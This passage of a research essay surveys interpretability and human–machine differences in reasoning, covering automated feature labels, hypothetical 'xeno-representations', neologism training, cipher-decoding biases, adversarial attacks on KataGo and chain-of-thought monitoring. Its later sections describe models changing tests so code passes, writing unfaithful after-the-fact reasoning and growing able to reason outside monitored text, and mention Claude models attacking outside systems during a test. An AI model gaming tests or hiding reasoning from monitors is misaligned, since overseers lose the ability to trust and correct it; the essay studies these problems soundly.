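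The proofs also cover only part of explaining a network. A researcher who has found the smallest circuit still has to work out what it does, and a larger circuit might be easier to understand. Nanda and colleagues recovered most of the clock algorithm without finding the smallest circuit.

### Better tools and partial explanations

The difficulties with current networks may not apply to networks that researchers train to be easier to read. When OpenAI forced nearly all of a model's weights to zero, the circuit for closing a quotation became small enough to follow. Ladner and Althoff's retraining and the crosscoder penalty likewise improved the tools. But OpenAI's sparse models are small, and an explanation of one may not hold for the ordinary models that people use.

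Researchers may also not need a complete explanation. To stop a model from giving a certain answer, they may need to find only one unit that the answer depends on, just as a doctor can use a drug that blocks one step of a disease without understanding every other step. Correcting a known arithmetic error takes less understanding than showing that a model will never help anyone make a weapon, because the second claim covers inputs nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the most serious failures.

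### AI systems as explainers

A language model can contain far more features than people could examine, so researchers increasingly use other models to write the first descriptions. Typically, a model receives texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short label for what they have in common. Researchers can then give the label to a model that was not given the activations and score the label by how accurately that model predicts them for new texts.

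In 2023, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4 to describe the roughly 307,000 units of a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Superposition may partly explain the low scores, since a short phrase cannot describe a unit that serves many unrelated features. Even a high score shows only that the description predicts when a unit is active. Researchers still need interventions to test whether the unit affects the model's answers.

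When there are millions of such labels, people can check only a sample by hand, and a false explanation may sound as convincing as a true one. If the model that writes the labels and the model that scores them make the same mistakes, more automatic scoring will not reveal them. Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability as one of six research directions in the field, and discuss safeguards and how to combine it with human analysis.

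Compact proofs offer one way to check an explanation without trusting the system that wrote it. Wu and colleagues designed their checking program so that no explanation can push the accuracy it guarantees above the network's true accuracy, though a false one may lower the guarantee. People would then have to trust only the checking program, which can be short and open to inspection.

This method works only for properties that people can define precisely, such as picking the largest of four numbers. Nobody has defined honest advice that precisely. The checking program also doesn't test whether a person can follow the explanation, so an AI system could supply one that gives an excellent guarantee but that no person could understand.

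## Could a model use concepts that people cannot grasp?

An explanation can be too long to follow even if every idea in it is familiar. A different problem would arise if a network sorted its inputs by a distinction for which people have no concept. Researchers might find the activations involved, and even change them to steer the network, without knowing what they represent. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models may contain such distinctions and proposes a way to look for them.

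### What "alien" can mean

People call AI systems alien for several reasons, most of which have nothing to do with concepts. Pierucci and colleagues cite Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called advanced AI an "alien mind" mainly because of how it comes about and how uneven its abilities are compared with a person's. Superhuman ability doesn't have to involve concepts that people cannot grasp. A pocket calculator, for example, has superhuman ability at multiplication, which people understand.

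Other writers discuss strange goals rather than strange concepts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss the possibility that a chatbot's friendly character is a role played by an underlying agent with very strange goals. But a strange goal can be easy to understand, even if it is as frightening as turning the world into paperclips.

Artiles and colleagues use "alien" to describe research directions that make sense but that existing scientists are unlikely to think of. Once someone writes such an idea down, other scientists can judge it in the usual way. The angle method for clock sums and the chess concepts that grandmasters seem to have picked up from AlphaZero are alien only in this sense.

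Pierucci and colleagues consider the stronger possibility that a model represents and uses a distinction for which no adequate human concept exists. They call this a xeno-representation, from the Greek word for stranger. None of the other kinds of strangeness implies it. For example, a system could be far more intelligent than people and still think entirely in human concepts. Even a small network with little intelligence could use a xeno-representation.

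### More distinctions than descriptions

Their definition starts from M, the set of all distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. Some of these match human concepts well enough, such as truthfulness or location, and make up the set H. The xeno-representations are whatever remains:

X = M \ H

People can understand unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. Anyone who knows about women and fish, for example, can understand what a mermaid is. But Pierucci and colleagues ask a question that people can't answer, which is what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what mathematical systems can prove about themselves. In a network, both ideas correspond to lists of activations, so averaging the two lists produces a halfway point. They accept that the existence of this point means nothing by itself. It would matter only if the model used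 the point, for example if pushing the activations towards it changed the model's writing in a consistent way.

One argument that concepts beyond human grasp could exist is based on comparing the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. A distinction divides a network's possible states into those that have some property and those that lack it. A description is a finite string of symbols, so in principle someone could put all descriptions in a numbered list, shortest first. If the network has infinitely many possible states, a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor implies that this list must miss some distinctions.

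We can build a set of states that no description on the list fits. We first pair each description with a different state. If a description includes its paired state, we leave that state out of the new set, and if it doesn't, we put the state in. The new set then differs from every description on at least one state.

The proof is correct, but it concerns possible distinctions, and a system may use hardly any of them. For example, if temperature can take any value between 0 and 40 degrees, there are more ways to divide the temperatures into two sets than there are finite descriptions. A thermostat that turns on the heat below 20 degrees uses only one of them. The argument also applies to brains, because the voltage of a brain cell varies continuously too, but that doesn't show that people think in concepts that can never be described.

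Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether trained models use such distinctions. They also point out that the numbers in a real network have limited precision, so the network has a finite number of possible states. Any distinction among those states can be described, if only by listing the states it includes. Ten units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and a row of 1,024 ones and zeros can describe any distinction among them. For 512 such units, as many as in the clock network's main layer, the row would need about 10¹⁵⁴ digits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For real networks, then, the argument concerns how long the descriptions are rather than whether they exist.

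Even this may concede too much, because Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as a description. Any distinction that a real network makes can be described by a program that contains the network's parameters, runs the network as far as the relevant layer and reports whether the pattern is present. Such a program might not help anyone understand the distinction, but it is no longer than the network and the instructions for reading it. A real network therefore uses none of the vast number of distinctions that have no feasible description. We can't tell by counting whether people can grasp the distinctions it does use.

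### How would researchers recognise one?

Pierucci and colleagues set three requirements for a candidate. Researchers must be able to find the same internal structure repeatedly across different texts. Changing it must have specific and repeatable effects on the model's computation or behaviour. Attempts to describe what it stands for must fail, or keep producing different answers, while the structure stays the same.

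Most of their practical advice is about the effects. As with other interventions, researchers should compare each change with random changes of the same size. They should also look for candidates in one set of data and test them in another, because someone who searches thousands of patterns and effects will find some striking pairs by luck.

For example, a hypothetical feature might be active for a false promise in a conversation, a musical phrase that seems about to end but doesn't, a law with an exception that changes how people should read it, software whose output depends on a conditional step near the end, and a picture whose apparent subject turns out to be part of the background. A person might call this "an expectation that proves wrong", but the feature could represent something more exact that the phrase only roughly describes.

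This feature is hypothetical, as are the paper's other candidates, including imagined types with names like "echoid" and "symmetroid". Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed xeno-representation. They discuss a real case in which Claude models attacked outside computer systems during a test, while one model's chain of thought repeatedly described the systems as simulated. But they say this is not evidence of a xeno-representation.

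The requirement that descriptions fail is the weakest part of the test, because a unit that takes part in several unrelated features can easily meet all three requirements. For example, if a unit responds to French, computer code and dates, it will do so reliably, changing it will have consistent effects, and no single label will fit. That would be a case of superposition, and a better tool might separate the unit's activity into three features that are easy to describe.

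Descriptions may also fail because nobody has yet had the right idea. Before Nanda and colleagues explained the clock network, its frequencies would probably have passed the test. They were stable, deleting them ruined the network's answers, and no researcher had a good explanation of what they did. So the test is useful for finding distinctions that people have not described, but it can't show that people never will describe them.

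### Lacking a concept and being unable to form one

Pierucci and colleagues sometimes write about concepts that people lack and sometimes about concepts that people cannot have. Concepts of the first kind surely exist. Nobody in 1800 had the concept of entropy, for example, but physics students now learn it in a few weeks. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether there are any concepts that people cannot have.

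In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to a grasp of that property. A monkey's mind, for example, is closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn suspected that human minds are closed to whatever explains how brains produce consciousness. People observe experiences only through introspection and brain cells only by examining a brain, and he thought neither method could supply a concept that connects the two.

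Daniel Dennett objected that comparing people to monkeys is a poor analogy, because a monkey cannot even understand the question of what an electron is. People can understand the question that McGinn says they can't answer, and language lets them build new concepts out of old ones without any obvious limit. This weakens the analogy, but it doesn't prove that people can understand everything.

Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) argues that people may have reason to believe in facts that they could never state or understand. Its main example is less relevant here because it concerns experience. A person could know all about a bat's sonar and still not know what it is like for the bat to use it. But biologists can find out which distinctions the bat makes, such as which echoes it treats as a moth and which as a leaf.

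Donald Davidson thought that the idea of a radically different set of concepts made no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he assumed that concepts go with a language, so completely alien concepts would require a language nobody could translate into ours. He asked what could show that it was a language at all. He argued that we could not appeal to most of its sentences being true, because we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation. For example, we know what it takes for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" to be true because we can state the condition in our own words, which is that snow is white.

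He also doubted that we could establish partial differences in concepts. To interpret a stranger at all, we have to assume that she agrees with us about most things. Where she still seems to disagree, we have no way to tell whether she has a different concept or just a different opinion.

Nagel answered in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with the example of people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine and can't understand general relativity, even with patient explanation. If everyone were like them, the theory would still be true, and a philosopher among them would be wrong to say that nothing lay beyond their concepts. We could be in the same position relative to some other kind of mind. This is a convincing reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence of any particular concept that we can't form.

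Davidson's argument is about languages, so it doesn't apply directly to a pattern of activations, but his question about evidence does. A loose wire in a radio has repeatable effects on the sound without standing for anything, so repeatable effects can't be enough to make something a concept. Pierucci and colleagues therefore also require a representation to track some regularity in the inputs. But to show that a pattern tracks a regularity, researchers have to learn a good deal about that regularity, so the better their evidence that the pattern represents something, the closer they come to describing what it represents.

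Still, someone may know a lot about a distinction without grasping it. A colour-blind person can learn which objects are red, sort them with an instrument and predict what other people will call them. Philosophers can argue about whether she has the full concept of red. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that people could know a pattern inside a model in a similar way, by learning which inputs activate it, which other patterns it resembles and what happens when researchers change it. That might be enough to predict the model's behaviour.

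### Why do researchers mostly find familiar concepts?

Interpretability researchers have found features for refusal, places, grammatical number, flattery and many other things that people already have words for. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens in such a large universe. If networks can organise information in so many ways, it is puzzling that what researchers find inside them looks so human.

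Their main answer is that researchers search with human labels. Someone who trains a probe has to decide in advance what it should detect. Network Dissection, an older method, compares the units of an image network with a fixed list of objects, materials and colours, so it can find only those. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but researchers usually judge its features by whether a person can name them. Published findings are therefore not a fair sample of what models contain.

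The other answer is that language models have mostly human concepts because they learn from human writing. Representing anger, money and politeness, for example, helps a model predict the next word of a letter of complaint. Pierucci and colleagues also expect a large overlap for this reason, but they argue that it need not be complete, since training could also produce intermediate distinctions that are useful for prediction and have no natural human meaning.

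Both explanations may be true, and studying networks that learn from something other than human text could help to separate them. An electronic nose, for example, records how a set of gas sensors responds over time, and a network learns to classify smells from these signals. The sensors distinguish between chemicals differently from a human nose. If the same tools found far more unnameable features in such networks than in language models, this would suggest that language models look familiar because they learn from human text. If the proportions were similar, biased searching would be the better explanation.

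The two explanations also lead to different expectations about more capable models. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they have only muddled versions of useful concepts (Evan Hubinger, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, 2019). He expected models' concepts to become clearer as the models approach human ability, then less and less familiar beyond it, because the models would find distinctions that work better than ours. Olah was extrapolating from his experience with networks that recognise images, and no superhuman language model was available to test his prediction about models beyond human ability.

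By contrast, John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out as a research project in 2021, implies that even a very advanced AI system should have our everyday concepts. Someone who wants to know whether a tree will shade the garden needs its height, width and position but not the position of every leaf. Wentworth proposes that most physical systems have short summaries like this, which contain nearly everything that matters at a distance. If so, a wide range of minds should learn roughly the same summaries, including human concepts such as "tree".

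Some evidence supports this. Capable networks increasingly group things in similar ways, at least locally. Pierucci and colleagues also mention a map of smells that a network learned from the structure of molecules. The map preserves the similarities people perceive and predicts how distantly related animals respond to the same substances.

But even if the hypothesis were true, models could still have xeno-representations, because it implies only that they share many of our concepts. Electrons and entropy are presumably natural abstractions, yet people had neither concept until the nineteenth century. Two networks could also share a concept that people lack, so finding the same concept in both doesn't show that people can understand it. Wentworth's hypothesis is a good reason to expect a large H, whereas Olah's conjecture is about whether X grows.

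### How much of a model's activity can it put into words?

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the related question of which parts of a model's activity are in a form that the model could report. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change to a layer's activations would make the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later on. They averaged the result over a thousand texts to find the change that generally has this effect, rather than one specific to a single context.

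The method gives every token its own direction in the activations. In the layers where it works best, only about 25 of these directions were typically active at once. Together they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. By this measure, at least nine-tenths of the variation is not in a form ready for the model to put into words.

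This small part had a large effect on the model's answers. When the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the direction for "spider" was active, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping it for the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the model had chosen something, such as a sport, and was about to name it. The researchers divided the pattern for the whole concept into its wordlike part, which made up about 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. When they swapped only the wordlike part, a different item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

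Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside the wordlike part mostly deal with low-level grammar and bookkeeping, so it would be a mistake to treat the other nine-tenths as a store of alien concepts. When Claude continued a text with lines of equal length, it broke its own lines in about the right place, although no number appeared in the wordlike part. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and the model answered correctly. Line length is a concept people grasp easily, but it wasn't in a reportable form until the researchers asked about it.

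The researchers got the same result with languages. They gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the wordlike part. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic says Claude still converses normally with this part suppressed, but without its more complex reasoning. Similarly, most people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

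These experiments are also poor evidence against xeno-representations. Each direction corresponds to an existing token, so the method can't identify a concept that has no word. In its basic form, it also misses familiar concepts that take several tokens to write. The tests of silent reasoning relied on steps with names, such as "spider" or "China". If Claude sometimes reasons through a distinction that nobody can name, these tests would have missed it.

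### Coining words for machine concepts

If people lack a word for something in a model, they could invent one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose doing this systematically, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. They expect useful words to be neither too exact, like a word for the precise position of the chairs around one table, nor too general, like "thing", which applies to almost everything.

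New words might also protect researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit whose activity roughly matched whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would have preferred a new label, to remind people that what the unit represents probably differs from what they mean by sentiment.

One objection is that a longer description in ordinary words would do just as well as a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer that without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and could not make words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for short names, but existing words may still be able to describe any concept. People can also have a concept without having a word for it. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers, who have only one, can see the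 difference and talk about it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also admit that naming a concept doesn't make people understand it, and they recommend starting with concepts just beyond what people already know.

The researchers tried out the idea by making a word for what a model considers good. Gemma, a small language model from Google, wrote several answers to each question and scored them itself. The researchers then trained a new word on its best and worst answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Gemma had often given its lowest scores to refusals. The average scores differed only modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, and existing words could easily express what people learned about Gemma's idea of quality.

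In October 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger set of experiments. The researchers added one new token at a time to a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma and trained only that token's embedding. Each of the 2,100 training examples paired a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new token, with an answer of the desired kind, such as one that flattered the user.

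They then asked Gemma what the new word meant. Nothing in the training had described it. To check the reply, they put the description into a new request in place of the word and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. In the results below, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples:

| Kind of answer | New word | Gemma's description | First synonym it gave |
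|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions work surprisingly well, but Gemma didn't write them alone. It answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini, turned the answers into one instruction. The answers often showed the behaviour in question. For example, Gemma might keep writing "like" while explaining a word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini used these strong clues to write the instruction. The single synonyms, which came straight from Gemma, did much worse.

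Some of the synonyms were odd. Gemma once suggested "lack" for the new word that meant a one-sentence answer. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini's median fell from 37 sentences to 4, even though it had never been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it shortens models' answers but people don't see its connection to brevity. People do understand the concept of brevity, though, and are puzzled only by why this word produces it.

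Nearly all the concepts in these experiments came from people, so the results mainly show that a model can learn a human concept through a new word. One exception is closer to a machine concept. The researchers trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the request and 67% of the time with the new word.

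Part of what it learned may be simple, since 63% of its answers to these requests were also short. The rest is harder to identify. Anyone can understand the definition and check an answer by running Gemini, but the definition doesn't show what the successful answers have in common, and a person reading the answers would have trouble picking out the successful ones.

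## Which differences between human and machine reasoning matter for understanding?

Gemma's new word is enough for a person who only wants answers to which Gemini assigns a high probability, but not for one who wants to recognise those answers herself. Whether she understands enough and how much a difference between human and machine reasoning matters both depend on her purpose. A difference matters for a purpose if someone who ignored it, and treated the system like a person who gave the same answers, would be less able to achieve that purpose.

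People try to understand AI systems for at least five purposes. They want to predict what a system will do in new cases and correct its errors. Some want to learn from it, as Go players did. They also need to decide how far to trust its self-reports, and whether to consider it competent or even think it has a mind.

With people, the same evidence often supports several conclusions at once. If a pupil gets twenty long divisions right, her teacher can guess where she might slip, believe her account of the steps, and expect her to get the next one right. The teacher can draw these conclusions because she has taught many other pupils and learned division in much the same way herself. Nobody has such long experience with language models, so twenty right answers from a model may support one of these conclusions but not the others.

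### Trained to predict text

Knowing what task shaped a system can help people predict its behaviour without looking inside it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) give an example from biology in *Embers of Autoregression*. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on stored seeds. Someone who knew how the two birds feed could have predicted this. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where how common it is should make no difference.

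Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. The writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z, and the reader counts back. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy". With a shift of 12, it becomes "Iqxx", which is no harder to decode by hand. But a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12.

GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, correctly decoded a message in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet: "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same message was encoded with a shift of 12, it incorrectly answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also decoded 51% of messages that were likely sequences of words but only 13% of unlikely ones.

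Ku and colleagues note that a Bayesian analysis leads to the same prediction. Bayes' theorem, a rule for combining evidence with prior expectations, gives

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) · P(answer)

The last term is how common the answer is as a piece of text. It does not affect a perfect decoder, because the middle term is then zero for every wrong answer. But suppose a model decodes imprecisely, so the middle term is 0.5 for the right answer and 0.01 for a wrong one. If the wrong answer is 100 times more common as text, it scores 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the right one scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the model gives the wrong answer.

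This also makes the errors hard to notice. A person who counts back the wrong number of places usually gets nonsense, whereas GPT-4's wrong answer was a fluent sentence. Anyone checking such a model should therefore look most carefully at cases where the right answer would be unusual, and should not trust an answer just because it reads well. People have a milder version of the same bias, for example when they read past a typing error.

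Since those tests of GPT-4, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, OpenAI's first such model. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

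o1's performance depended less on how common a task was than earlier models' performance did. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens for the second letters. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. So extra reasoning often made up for a task's unfamiliarity, but did not remove its effect.

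More recent studies support the same conclusion, though none covers the strongest models of late 2026. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method for writing better instructions and found that it helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. The models that benefited included weaker reasoning models. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) gave eleven models 25 famous logic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different solutions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered puzzles, where they often confidently repeated the memorised solution.

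Making a puzzle easier for people doesn't always make it easier for AI models. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models, including reasoning models, tended to fail on trivial versions of puzzles they could solve in their original form. A trivial version of the river-crossing puzzle, for example, might give the farmer a boat big enough to carry the wolf, the goat and the cabbage at once.

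The training objective also affects what people can learn from a system. AlphaGo Zero, which was trained to win at Go rather than to imitate human players, dropped some traditional corner patterns. A model that learns from human text is more likely to reproduce the familiar solution. But this is only a tendency, since a language model found the new construction for Erdős's problem about unit distances.

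### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays at a superhuman level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that researchers trained specifically to beat it. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The opponent lets KataGo build a connected ring around some of the opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it.

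The plan worked even when KataGo's search took up to ten million steps per move. The research team's Go expert learned to carry it out without a computer and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs. Ratings based on ordinary games would have predicted almost no chance of a human win. Such large rings are presumably rare in ordinary games, so the weakness didn't show in KataGo's record.

The flaw was also hard to correct. KataGo's developer added positions from these attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new opponent using the same general plan still won 65% of its games. After the developer added more positions, another opponent, which made a bigger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. The attacks used different arrangements of stones inside the ring, but a person could easily handle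 all of them. The retraining did help, since the original attack had won more often, but KataGo did not seem to learn the general rule that a ring can die like any other group.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against conclusions like "KataGo never understood Go." They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. Intelligence is more general if it works for more goals in more environments, but nobody can list and weigh all of these without making arbitrary choices. They therefore reject a single scale on which AI systems pass animals and then people.

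Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar intelligence, which resembles ours, from strange intelligence. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do and inwardly familiar if it uses the same mechanisms. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make, sometimes on the same kind of task.

Altered images can fool networks, and critics have called this proof that a network's concepts are a "Potemkin village", a false front that looks right only from the usual angle. One reply cites a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that networks respond consistently to real features of such images. The network's label is therefore not random, even though it is wrong by human standards. The same reply points out that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence.

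This is a good reply to anyone who infers from one bizarre error that a system has no competence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally cautious about inferring competence from success. A high IQ test score may indicate wider abilities in people, but nobody has shown that it indicates the same abilities in a language model.

The comparison with illusions has a limit. Someone who learns that two lines only look different in length can measure them with a ruler instead of relying on her eyes. KataGo had no comparable way to check its judgement, and even retraining did not fix that judgement. A person who relies on such a program therefore has reason to worry about a blind spot, even if the blind spot is no reason to deny the program's skill.

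### Does an unfamiliar method count against competence?

A different objection to machine competence is about how a system gets its right answers. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) names two ways people wrongly hold models to human standards. "Auxiliary oversight" means overlooking a side obstacle that makes a model fail at a task despite having the underlying competence. For example, a model that reads tokens rather than letters may miscount the letters in a word for reasons that have little to do with counting. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from the one people use.

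The clock network is a useful case for their argument. It gets nearly all unseen sums right, so it would be odd to deny that it can add just because it combines waves instead of subtracting 113. By that standard, a person who used the network's method on paper couldn't add either.

The strongest reply is that a system's method determines how it performs outside the tested range. Suppose two programs correctly decode every message with a shift of 13, so we can't distinguish them by testing that shift. One counts back through the alphabet, and the other looks up each letter in a table of 26 pairs, such as W and J. The first uses a method that works for shift ciphers in general, so it can decode a shift of 12 if someone changes one number, while the second gets every letter wrong.

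This reply doesn't show that human methods are better. A pupil who had memorised the table would fail in the same way, and a very strange method might work for every shift. The range of cases in which a method works is what matters, and likeness to human reasoning is only a clue to that range. The clue is useful when people already know how a human method generalises. A teacher who sees a pupil count back 13 letters can be fairly sure that the pupil could count back 12. For an unfamiliar method, researchers have to establish the range by testing more widely or working out the mechanism, and an explanation of the mechanism needs testing too.

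Millière and Rathkopf's argument and the reply are therefore compatible. An unfamiliar method is a reason to test a system more widely before relying on it, but it doesn't settle whether the system understands. KataGo judges most groups of stones competently but misjudges some ring-shaped groups. Saying this is more useful than saying whether KataGo understands Go, because opponents can use it to choose where to attack and developers can use it to decide what to fix.

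Competence doesn't settle the harder question of whether a system has a mind. The Decoder reports that Pachocki accepts that models reason but adds that this "doesn't mean it's the same as how humans reason". Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the moral consequences depend on why intelligence matters. A strange intelligence could deserve moral concern if intelligence matters for its own sake. But if it matters because intelligent animals also tend to be sentient, the link may not hold for machines. In that case, a difference in mechanism matters a great deal because it weakens the inference from intelligent behaviour to feelings.

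### How much can a reader learn from written reasoning?

A chain of thought seems to offer a way round these difficulties, since anyone can read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations recommended checking it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that this would miss some misbehaviour and that later models might be harder to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers.

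A model asked to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests could change the tests instead. A person who sees only that the program now passes wouldn't know this, but the model's chain of thought may state the plan openly. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that if training rewards only the result and ignores the reasoning text, nothing in training directly encourages the model to hide a bad plan. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look good. As a result, McCoy and colleagues could count o1's reasoning tokens but not read them.

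A readable chain of thought may not contain the reasons for the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) summarises several studies of this. In one from 2023, a model often had its answer to a factual question before it wrote its reasons, and larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks. In another, from 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found reasons made up after the fact in 7% to 13% of cases across models in everyday use, even though nobody had tried to mislead the models. These rates include only the cases that the researchers' test could detect, so the remaining explanations were not necessarily accurate.

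Training that rewards only correct answers sometimes makes chains of thought hard to read, with odd metaphors, extremely compressed sentences or text that barely resembles a human language. Readers can at least see that such text is obscure, but a fluent explanation can be false without any visible sign of it.

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". He gives no figures, but his statement is more credible because it describes a weakness in his own company's main method of checking its models.

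OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports two of these reasons with experiments. The researchers measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training also reasoned better without writing, and some changes to a model's design had the same effect. Rewarding models for results and training them on text from other models could increase their control over the chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for how much a reader could learn from a chain of thought. For example, a model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its real reasoning.

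Design changes might move more of the reasoning out of the text. Fortune (2026), following a report by The Information, said that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, uses "recurrent depth" to do part of its reasoning outside natural language. The claim is unconfirmed, but the small models that searched maps with continuous thoughts showed that such a design is possible. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that human-centred assumptions may hold research back, including the idea that models must reason in natural language. Dropping that assumption could make models more capable or efficient, but it could also leave readers with less of the reasoning to check.

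Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. A written plan to change the tests gives a reader good reason to stop the model, but the absence of such a plan is weaker evidence that the model will leave the tests alone. That evidence becomes weaker still as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

### Differences that matter little for most purposes

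Hardware is the most obvious difference between humans and machines, but it rarely affects what people need to know about a system's reasoning. A program that decodes ciphers by counting back letters makes the same mistakes on a laptop as on a large server, and correcting them requires changing the program, not the chip. Hardware matters for speed and perhaps, if Searle was right, for whether a system has a mind.

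A different method also matters little if it gives the correct answer on every possible input, because the objection about untested cases no longer applies. Researchers can run the clock network on every pair of numbers. For any pair it gets right, a user can predict its answer by ordinary addition and ignore the waves.

Few systems allow such a complete check. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits each, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. For such a task, people need a proof or a good account of the method before they can say the answers are always right. Even then, how a system reaches its answers matters to someone who wants to learn the method or to check a self-report, such as Claude's mistaken account of its addition.

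The table shows how much each difference matters for the five purposes, with the evidence for each judgement.

| Difference | Predicting new cases | Correcting errors | Learning from the system | Trusting self-reports | Crediting competence or a mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to predict text | A lot: o1 decoded 47% of the least likely messages and 92% of the most likely | A lot: GPT-4's wrong answer was a fluent sentence, so errors are easy to miss | Some: models often repeat known solutions to altered puzzles, but one found a new construction in mathematics | A lot: Claude learned to describe addition from people's explanations, not from its own steps | Some: GPT-4's failure with a shift of 12 limits what its success with 13 proves |
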